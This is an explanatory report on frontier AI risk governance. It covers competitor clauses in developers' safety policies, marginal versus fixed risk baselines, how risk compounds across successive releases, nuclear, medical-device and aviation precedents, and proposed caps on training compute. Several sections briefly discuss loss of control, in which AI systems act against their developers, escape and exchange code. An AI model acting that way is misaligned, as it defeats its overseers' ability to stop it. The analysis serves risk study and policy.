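The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. If OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 50 per cent, OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still be the more protective of the two. The requirement not to increase overall risk is therefore the main limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

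### The clauses in late 2026

Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026, but the version that took effect in July still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Competitors have also become more important to the policy's rationale than they were in 2025, when they were the reason for an exception. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for the 2026 rewrite was that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones.

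OpenAI's clause probably still applies, since the company does not appear to have replaced its 2025 framework.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework removed a sentence that made the company's adoption of the protocols depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. But the same revision loosened the security comparison in one respect. The February 2025 version referred to widely available models that had not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks, while the September version refers to public models with weaker security and drops the condition about severe risks.

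Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice as allowing companies to decide how much protection against theft a model needs by comparing it with existing open-weight models. That makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one that is freely available. It is less clear whether companies may use the same comparison to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

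### When matching a competitor adds no risk

Before a company can say that weaker safeguards would make no difference, it has to establish how capable the competitor's model is and how well protected it is. Both are difficult. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether even its own model had definitely crossed a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that small differences in prompts and methods can change test results, and that developers often publish too little detail for others to compare models. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret. Open-weight models are the easiest to check because any company can download and test them.

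Even with perfect information, Williams and colleagues argue, three conditions must hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same.

**Attackers know about the riskier model.** Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. All know about company A's popular model, but only 40 know that company B's equally capable model has weak safeguards. If A lowers its safeguards to B's level, the number who can get help rises from 40 to 100, although neither model has become more capable. Williams and colleagues consider this condition questionable.

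Attackers can probably switch from one model to another easily in most cases, but moving from a hosted service to an open-weight model can require suitable hardware and technical skill. An attacker who would struggle to set up the open-weight model may already have an account with a company that is about to relax its rules.

**One assumption is that the two models are no more useful together than alone.** Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. RAND observed one model building on another's progress in a cyberattack, which supports their view. If a company lowers its safeguards, its model may supply the one skill that the competitor's model lacks.

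These conditions are most plausible for a skilled attacker who follows AI closely and can run any model, and least plausible for novices, whom developers worry about most when they set thresholds for biological weapons.

### Accidents and loss of control

Harm from accidents depends on how many people use a model, so a company with weak safeguards adds to the harm even if a competitor's safeguards are already weak. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious case of harmful medical advice per million users. One company has weak safeguards and 10 million users, while a second has 100 million users and has so far prevented all such cases. If the second company adopts the same weak safeguards, the number of people harmed rises from 10 to 110. These users are not looking for the most dangerous model, so the argument that attackers would go elsewhere does not apply.

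Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, differs even more from misuse because each system is a separate possible source of the disaster. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, and a second model like it could double the probability. The second model may add less risk if both share a hidden flaw, because their failures are then not independent. Several escaped models might also interact in unpredictable ways, for example by exchanging code.

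*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk of each scenario first without language models and then with them. This works for cyberattacks, which criminals carried out long before AI. It works differently for loss of control, because a world without AI has no such risk. A model's marginal risk of loss of control over a pre-AI baseline is therefore the same as its absolute risk. Only a post-AI baseline can make the marginal risk look small, by comparing one dangerous system with others.

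### Open-weight releases make the baseline permanent

The post-AI baseline can fall again if a developer withdraws a closed model or strengthens its safeguards, but an open-weight model's contribution to the baseline is permanent once people have downloaded it. Suppose a company lowers its safeguards because a competitor's closed model is poorly protected. The company loses that justification if the competitor fixes the problem, but would keep it permanently if the competitor's model were open-weight.

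The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. The lag is currently roughly four to seven months, so most of what the leading closed models can do soon becomes a permanent part of the baseline.

An open model can be riskier than a closed model with the same test scores. The operator of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, whereas anyone can retrain an open model to remove its refusals. An open-weight release that only matches an existing closed model may therefore add considerable risk, even though it does not raise the running maximum. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope to let a developer justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

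*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) gives advice for releasing open-weight models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework recommends that developers test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by retraining it, and set capability thresholds lower than for closed models. It also recommends that developers suspend any release that would cross a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in a field such as biological or cyber attacks.

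The amount of scrutiny, however, depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed models at the time. Models that exceed them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, models at the same level need standard evaluations, and those well below need only lighter measures. A developer that always stayed well behind the leaders could therefore receive light scrutiny indefinitely, even after its models had overtaken today's best closed models. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by warning that small increases across releases can compound, and by advising developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capability should change the threshold for release.

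Tse and colleagues also recommend staged releases, using GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to stop. But a review after the weights are published can change only the next decision. If a developer finds that a published model has crossed a red line, Tse and colleagues can recommend only that others take defensive measures.

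### How much can one developer's restraint prevent?

The case for a post-AI baseline is partly practical. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company held to a fixed standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and might be unable to meet it without industry-wide or international rules. Anthropic made a stronger claim in its 2026 policy, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It argued that if responsible developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. On this view, a careful company reduces the total risk by staying at the frontier. Comparing two models cannot test that claim, because it depends on who would otherwise lead the field and what they would do.

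According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A fixed baseline has the same weakness if the company that would have to stop also does the measuring.

The most serious objection to marginal reasoning is that if every developer uses it, each can find that it adds little risk even when the total risk is very high. If three developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 3 per cent, and the third developer adds about 1.0 percentage point. If each developer's chance is 90 per cent, the total is 99.9 per cent, but the third developer adds only 0.9 points, slightly less than before, because a catastrophe was already almost certain.

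The small figure is correct for the question the third developer asked, because its withdrawal would hardly reduce the risk if the other two carried on. But all three can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The calculation also leaves out the option of stopping together and the possibility that an extra competitor makes the others take more risks.

How a company should respond depends partly on how much of the risk it bears itself. When the danger falls mostly on other people, each company may gain by continuing even if the others stop, and only outside enforcement is likely to change that. If a company thought its own project had a high chance of killing everyone, including its staff, it would have little reason to continue if the others stopped, so it would mainly need assurance that they would stop.

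People also disagree about whether Anthropic ever promised to stop alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not adopt similar commitments, though he accepted that Anthropic had made it easy to think otherwise. In a LessWrong discussion of the rewrite, a critic replied that the original text had clearly presented an unconditional commitment, and that making it conditional was a massive change. The difference matters because other companies can rely on an unconditional promise when deciding whether to slow down, but a conditional one helps them only if they know what would satisfy the condition.

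One company's restraint protects the public from misuse for only the few months until a comparable open-weight model appears, or for less time if another company releases a closed one sooner. This benefit is modest but not negligible. The claim that restraint achieves little is weaker for accidents, because restraint protects the company's own users, and for loss of control, because it removes one possible source of the disaster.

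### Would better reporting help?

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. This would take little effort and clear up some confusion. But disclosure alone would change little in the series of ten releases, because every developer could truthfully report a 5 per cent rise over a post-AI baseline.

Reporting against both baselines would be more informative. At the tenth release, the developer would have to publish both the increase in risk from that release, 5 per cent, and the total increase since 2023, 63 per cent. A regulator could use the smaller figure when deciding about one model and the larger one when deciding whether the whole industry needs stricter rules.

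The comparison with a fixed baseline is also easier to measure. If estimates of the yearly chance are accurate only to within 20 per cent, nobody could detect a single 5 per cent step, but they could detect a rise from 1.00 to 1.63 per cent, because the lowest estimate of the second figure (1.30) is above the highest estimate of the first (1.20). Pre-AI estimates can also draw on a longer historical record than estimates for a world that already has last month's models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* builds its pre-AI estimates from the past frequency of attacks, case studies and expert review.

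A fixed baseline date also has problems. The companies have not agreed on one. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology refers to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic chose 2023. The conditions of the chosen year also become harder to reproduce over time. A test group meant to have only a search engine may now see AI-written answers at the top of the results, so the testers have to block them.

The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, cheaper laboratory equipment and other non-AI changes might raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1.00 per cent in 2023 to 1.20 per cent today, while AI raises it further to 1.80 per cent. The increase is 0.80 percentage points against a 2023 baseline and 0.60 against a baseline of today's world without AI. The 2023 baseline is the right one for deciding whether society is safe enough, and the other is right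 for deciding how much of the problem AI has caused. Developers who report a pre-AI baseline should therefore say whether it represents an earlier year or today's world with only AI removed.

Choosing a baseline date does not settle which company should act. If earlier releases have already used up the permitted increase in risk, a strict fixed baseline stops the next developer even when its model adds no risk, while the developers that caused the increase keep selling theirs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to check. That would discourage companies from undercutting one another, but it would not prevent the total risk from rising over the series of ten releases, because more capable models can add risk even if everyone's safeguards stay equally strict.

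Chen and Alaga also ask developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers could restrict access to closed models or withdraw the most dangerous versions. For open-weight models already in circulation, the remaining options are defences such as faster software repairs and checks on synthetic DNA orders, which governments and other companies would have to help put in place.

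## Can the risks of successive releases be held to a total limit?

A regulator can hold the risks of successive AI releases to a total limit only if someone can estimate each release's risk and how far those risks overlap. US nuclear regulators come close to doing this for changes at a single power plant. For AI, researchers have built quantitative models of some kinds of cyberattack, but nobody has a credible figure for the total risk. A numerical risk budget could therefore be one input to decisions about AI today, but it could not decide them alone.

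### Twenty releases at 1 per cent each

Suppose each release has a probability p of ever causing a catastrophe, so the probability that it does not is 1 − p. If the outcome of one release has no bearing on the others, the probability that none of n releases causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 releases carries an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the combined risk is about 18 per cent. After 69 such releases, a catastrophe would be more likely than not, even though every release had stayed within a limit of 1 per cent.

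A regulator can also use the formula to calculate each release's limit from the total. If the combined risk of 20 releases must stay below 1 per cent, each can have a risk of at most about 0.05 per cent. With 100 releases, the limit is about 0.01 per cent each.

Adding the 20 risks gives 20 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts more than once the cases in which several releases cause a catastrophe. But unlike the formula, the sum doesn't require the risks to be independent. However much they overlap, the combined probability can't be higher than their sum or lower than the largest of them, so in this example it must lie between 1 and 20 per cent. A regulator who knows nothing about the overlap can therefore keep the combined risk below the limit by keeping the sum below it. This works only if the individual estimates are right, cover the same harms and period, and include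 any harm that models cause together.

### Why the answer may be far from 18 per cent

Models may fail for the same reason. Suppose one company trains all 20 models with the same method, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the method has a flaw that would make every one of them cause a catastrophe. The whole series then has the same 1 per cent risk as each model, because either all the models fail or none does. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from causes of its own, the combined risk is about 10 per cent. A shared flaw lowers the combined risk but makes testing less reassuring, since testers who miss the flaw in one model will probably miss it in all 20.

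The combined risk also depends on whether new models replace old ones. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent risk for every year it is in service, and a new one comes out every seven weeks, as leading models recently have. If each model replaces the last, 20 releases take about 2.7 years and have a combined risk of about 2.7 per cent. If the same 20 models all stay in service until the end of that period, they accumulate about 28 years of service, and the combined risk is about 25 per cent.

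A more general formula uses time in service instead of counting releases:

combined risk = 1 − e^(−H)

Here H is the sum, over all models, of each model's yearly risk multiplied by its years in service. If a model's risk depends on how many people use it, H should also account for the number of users. The formula still assumes that the models' risks are independent.

Better defences can keep the total risk below a limit indefinitely. If the first release carries a 1 per cent risk and each later release carries 20 per cent less risk than the one before, the sum never exceeds 5 per cent, however many releases follow. If every release carries a 1 per cent risk, the total eventually passes any limit below 100 per cent. A permanent limit on total risk therefore requires the risk per release to fall fast enough, or the releases to stop.

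### Which dangers add up

For misuse, the shared-cause case is usually the closest fit, because releasing another model does not increase the number of people who want to carry out a biological attack. If attackers know about the available models and can switch between them, the risk depends mainly on the best model they can get. It is then better to limit the yearly chance of an attack using any available model than to limit the sum of the risks from each model. That chance can rise whenever a new model is more capable than all earlier ones, and fall when defences improve.

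Accident risks come closer to simply adding up across models, because accidents rise with the number of users. Ten models with 10 million users each would cause about as many accidents as one equally safe model with 100 million users. The expected numbers of accidents can be added even if the accidents are not independent. But people who switch from an old model to an equally safe new one do not add to the expected total, so a regulator should count use rather than the number of models.

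The independence formula suits loss of control best, because each system could cause the disaster separately. Even there, its estimate of 18 per cent for 20 models with a 1 per cent risk each is probably too high, since related models are likely to share some flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, with little outside scrutiny. Counting only releases can therefore miss part of the risk, so the count should begin earlier.

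### Limits stated as risk

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed that AI companies define risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. A company could compare its risk estimate for a new model directly with the limit. It could also use the limit to set a capability threshold, by mapping how an attack might unfold and finding the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capability is easier to measure than risk, and that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

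A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also lets the company compare dangers. If it expresses biological and cyber risk in expected deaths, for example, it can see whether it tolerates much more of one than the other. But a company that can't change the limit may be tempted to lower its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate each step of an attack so that no one person controls the result.

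Many industries set two limits on risk. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, such industries commonly require a company to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A similar middle range would be useful for a series of AI releases, because a company with a single limit has little reason to stay far below it.

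In May 2024, a month before the proposal, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU also announced that they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in France. But under their promise, the companies could base their thresholds on capabilities instead of estimated risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in 2026 that this was still the usual practice.

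Raman and colleagues recommended safety margins to allow for uncertainty, but doubted that estimates for rare events could provide a clear threshold, because they expected the range of plausible figures to be very broad. Under the EU's code of practice, providers are expected to model risks and leave a safety margin, but they may give a rating such as "moderate" instead of a probability. Regulators cannot add up such ratings to get the total risk of successive releases.

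### What a limit should apply to

Every limit on risk applies to a unit, such as one model or one year, and the total risk can still grow through anything the limit doesn't restrict, such as the number of models or years. The following examples assume that everyone is exactly at the limit and that the risks are independent.

| Limit | What can still grow | Example of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for each model | Number of models | 63% for 1,000 models |
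| 1% a year for each developer | Number of developers, and years | 18% a year for 20 developers |
| 1% a year for all developers together | Number of years | 39.5% over 50 years |
| 1% over 50 years for all developers together | Nothing within the 50 years | 1% |

If a limit applies to each model separately, the total risk can approach 100 per cent as more models are released. Such a limit also gives companies a reason to split their products. A general model with a 1 per cent risk might exceed the limit, while ten specialised models with a 0.1 per cent risk each could comply and together add almost the same risk. A limit per developer would remove that incentive, but the total would still rise with every new company.

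Aviation has the same gap. US regulators want failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, but this rule does not limit the total number of failures. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at that rate would have one such failure every 20 years on average. If it flew twice as many hours, it would average one every ten years, even though no aircraft had become less safe. People may accept this because the benefits of flying grow too.

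US regulators have merged several risk limits for rocket launches into one. Each launch once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The limit is now 100 in a million for all three together, according to Koessler and colleagues. That is close to the old total of 90 in a million, but an operator can now accept more risk from one hazard if it reduces the risk from another. An AI developer could likewise divide a total risk limit between models, if its risk estimates were good enough to add together.

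The limit's time unit needs care because an AI release can cause harm years later. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take longer. A limit that counts only harm within a year of release could miss much of the danger. One solution would be to count all of a release's estimated future risk in the year it comes out. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw.

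A limit for all of society avoids these gaps, but somebody has to divide it among developers. Suppose a government allows a total risk of 1 per cent over ten years and splits it equally among four developers. Each gets about 0.25 per cent, or 0.0125 per cent for each of 20 releases. A fifth developer could enter only if the others gave up some of their share. Allocating the risk in order of release would avoid negotiations over shares but encourage companies to hurry.

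### How nuclear regulators count small changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a method for keeping small increases in risk from building up. An operator may propose a licence change that slightly raises the chance of an accident, such as inspecting certain pipes less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how the operator can justify the change.

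The operator starts with a mathematical model of how equipment failures, human errors and events such as fires could combine to cause an accident at the plant. The model gives a core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the reactor's core. The NRC compares both this total and the proposed increase with its guidelines.

| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the proposal |
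|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A parallel set of guidelines covers large early releases of radioactive material, with every figure ten times lower. The NRC treats all these boundaries as approximate, because its reviewers also look at safety margins and backup systems.

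If the table were the only check, many small changes could add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose a plant has a total of 0.5 in 10,000 and proposes a series of changes that each add 0.9 in a million. Each change is in the lowest band, but the 56th would take the total past 1 in 10,000. The guide therefore says that decisions should "track and consider the cumulative effect" of changes, including those that reduce risk. The operator's model must reflect earlier changes, and a proposal close to the guideline values must describe their combined effect and the trend. If there are signs that the total is considerably above 1 in 10,000, the operator should look for ways to lower it.

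The cumulative effect was once more prominent. A staff paper, NRC (1997), quotes a draft principle that increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" should be small. The 2018 version of that principle mentions only the increases, and the cumulative effect appears in a separate list of what the NRC's staff expect.

The NRC also restricts how operators may offset one risk against another. An operator can submit several changes together, so that some reduce risk enough to offset others that increase it, but must show how much risk each of the latter adds. The operator should not trade a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a burst steam-generator tube, for a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. For AI, a similar rule might stop a developer from offsetting a greater cyber risk with a claimed reduction in a remote danger when nobody can check the claim.

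The guide allows operators to add the average risks from different hazards because it treats them as independent. It also warns that the estimates may not be equally realistic, since analysts often use more cautious assumptions for hazards they consider minor. The NRC's main concern about implementing changes is that a change to a whole class of equipment could make many parts fail for the same reason. It therefore expects operators to monitor the equipment afterwards and introduce changes gradually when the uncertainty is high. An AI company could similarly try a new training method on one model before using it across all its products.

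The NRC's guide is not binding, and it does not cover changes that an operator may make without the NRC's approval. It also applies to each plant separately. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, and the accidents were independent, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be about 26 per cent. The guide is good evidence that a regulator can track small changes to one well-understood machine, but it is not a precedent for a limit on a whole industry.

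### Medical devices approved by resemblance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many moderate-risk medical devices through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, found in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that this comparison generally requires no evidence that the new device is safe or effective.

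A 1990 law made long chains of approvals possible. According to the Institute of Medicine, it let manufacturers use predicates that came onto the market after the original device law, as well as older ones. Each newly cleared device can therefore serve as the predicate for the next.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of predicates for the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal moves against metal, through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years. One failure doesn't show how often such chains go wrong, and many devices cleared this way may be safe. But it does show that a long chain of previously cleared devices is poor evidence of a new design's safety if nobody has tested that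 design adequately.

The 2011 review committee concluded that the 510(k) route as a whole lacked the legal basis to be a reliable safety check before sale and could not become one, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011). The committee recommended that the FDA gather the information needed to design a replacement that would combine checks before sale with better monitoring afterwards, but the FDA kept the 510(k) route.

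The 510(k) process can clear a dangerous device even when it is identical to its predicate, if nobody ever established that the predicate was safe. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's code of practice has a similar weakness, because the earlier model can qualify just by having been on the market before the code appeared. The comparison would be much stronger evidence of safety if the earlier model always had to have passed a full assessment.

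### At least as safe as before

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, a French acronym for "globally at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it as requiring a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If regulators had applied it to the series of ten AI releases that each raised the chance of an attack by 5 per cent, every release would have failed.

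The GAMAB principle limits total risk when a new system replaces an old one. If a railway replaces its signals with equally safe ones and traffic stays the same, the expected number of accidents does not rise. If it builds a second line that is as safe and as busy as the first, the expected number doubles. GAMAB would therefore work better for AI models that a company withdraws when it releases their replacements than for open-weight models, which stay in circulation.

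A more capable AI model could still comply if its safeguards improved enough to offset the added danger. But the regulator would need to measure the resulting risk. It could also again miss a series of small increases unless it compared every replacement with one fixed reference model.

### What AI regulators would need

Nuclear regulators can estimate a risk that is too small to measure by watching one plant, such as 1 in 10,000 per year. Pumps, valves and operators fail often enough for analysts to measure those failures and calculate how they might combine. AI has little comparable data on catastrophes or on many of the steps that might lead to them.

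Estimating the missing figure from a good record alone would take a long time. If N model-years pass without a catastrophe, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk per model is below about 3/N. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 model-years. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when each new generation can do things that the last one couldn't.

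An AI model is also harder to define for assessment than a nuclear plant. An NRC analysis describes a particular plant as its owner built and operates it. An AI model can gain new tools or more computing time for its answers after its assessment, and other companies can build products on it that the developer has never seen. A model distilled from it may also inherit dangerous abilities without appearing in its record. A risk ledger for AI would need rules for all these cases, much as the EU needed rules for counting compute.

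Nobody keeps such a ledger covering all developers. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know most about their models and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society. The EU's AI Office receives reports from several large providers, so it could be a starting point, but the code does not require them to express risk in a common unit. A national ledger would also miss much of the risk from models that foreign developers release for anyone to download.

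### How far AI risk models had got by 2026

In February 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* called quantitative risk modelling for advanced AI "nascent". The most developed work was on cyberattacks. Researchers had built nine models of cyberattack risk, estimating it first without AI and then with it. For each model, they divided a typical attack into steps, used test results to judge how much AI would change each step, and combined the steps into an estimate of the harm.

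In an invented example, 50 criminal groups attempt an attack each year. Half get into the target's network, 20 per cent of those take control of important systems, and 10 per cent of those obtain a ransom. That gives 0.5 successful attacks a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60 and doubles the share of intruders who take control of important systems to 40 per cent, the result is 1.2 attacks a year. Each assumption in the model is a separate figure, so an expert who thinks 40 per cent is too high can change it and see how much the result changes.

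The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent. Two steps that each stop half the groups would then let a quarter through. But if the same skilled groups succeed at both, half get through. This overlap makes a successful attack more likely, whereas at least one catastrophe becomes less likely when the risks of 20 models overlap. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that public attempts to put numbers on AI risk tended to overlook such dependencies.

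Touzet and colleagues also found that most published estimates only measured what a model could do. A risk estimate must combine a capability score with information about who might attack, what they would target and how much damage they could cause. They suggest a system in which developers must model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits that society set in advance.

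Methods for adding different kinds of harm together are even less developed. A total for one AI model might include stolen money, deaths and discrimination, which have no natural common unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that companies' safety policies often include no method for combining such risks. Weighted sums are possible, but the weights are value judgements, and a low average can hide one unacceptable danger.

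Loss of control is the hardest case because it has no relevant history. Analysts can ask experts for probabilities, but disagreements about yearly risk become very large over time. If one expert puts the risk at 0.1 per cent a year and another at 10 per cent, their totals over 20 years are about 2 per cent and 88 per cent. A risk budget of 5 per cent would last more than 20 years under the first estimate but less than one year under the second.

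Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine risk estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. For example, an engineer can design a valve that closes when the power fails, then test that it does. AI developers train their models instead of designing each part, so they cannot yet offer comparable guarantees about how a model will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. Without such systems, a risk budget for AI would depend heavily on the estimates that are hardest to make.

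## What kinds of cap on AI training have been proposed?

Most proposals to cap AI training limit the compute of each run but not the number of runs. Others limit computing hardware, the measured capability of models, or the pace of progress. A limit on the total compute across all runs would most closely resemble a carbon budget, but none of the proposals with published numbers compared below sets one.

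| What the cap limits | Effect on the number of runs | What an inspector has to count |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of each run | None | Operations in each large run |
| Computing speed or stock of chips | Limits how much training fits into a year | Chips, including hidden ones |
| Total compute of all runs | Allows a few large runs or many small ones | Operations in every run, large or small |
| Measured capability | None, while each model stays below the line | Scores on tests |
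| Pace of progress | None, but spreads the gains over time | Change in the best scores between two dates |

### A ceiling on each run

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most start from a threshold of training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals that go into detail on enforcement. Four of them give numbers:

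- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a "pause button" that would work through controls on chips.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full draft agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task.
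- *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, combines prohibitions with licences.
- Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) proposes hard limits on both training and running AI.

The table also includes two earlier treaty drafts. One is from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), and the other is Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, as Scholefield and colleagues report it. Training limits are in FLOP.

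| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Regulates or monitors training above | Limit on speed or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, treaty draft | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | – |
| Bilge, treaty draft | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ (reserved for a joint international laboratory) | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² | 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – |
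| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with a licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, with reporting above 10¹⁸ |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict limit in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. This entry is doubtful because the proposal's discussion of thresholds gives 10²⁵ only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and describes it as a level that triggers closer scrutiny.

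The proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times what Scher and colleagues would allow but just under the level at which Aguirre's limits would require its developer to report it. Miotti supported a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and one of 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*. The same figure can also set different limits, because Miotti's treaty counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or take the raw total, whichever is higher.

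A cap on each training run does not stop a developer from training many models just below it. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, similarly limited each underground nuclear test by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. This held back development of the largest warheads but did not limit the number of tests.

Aguirre would limit the total computation that goes into a model. A developer who kept training the same weights would eventually reach the limit, but the count would restart at zero for a new model.

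Some proposals would introduce a global cap in stages. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed that the United States and the United Kingdom introduce national caps immediately. The first country to do so would then draft a treaty for a worldwide moratorium, and the treaty's members would review the threshold at least once a year.

### How the MIRI draft would work

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement for a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. It starts with controls on hardware. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners could keep using their chips for permitted work, such as running existing models.

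The draft then divides new training into three bands:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking. A run of 10²² takes about a week on 16 H100s.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.
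- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Existing models need a separate rule because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, so no government could stop people from using them. The draft instead limits further training of any existing model to 10²³ FLOP. Miotti's 2023 treaty is stricter and would require governments to prohibit even the possession of models above its ceiling, which would be very hard to enforce against copies people have already downloaded.

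The lower limit could stop upgrades like DeepSeek's from V3 to R1. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Both figures are rounded, but the difference suggests that the draft would have blocked R1 even if V3 had already existed when the agreement took effect.

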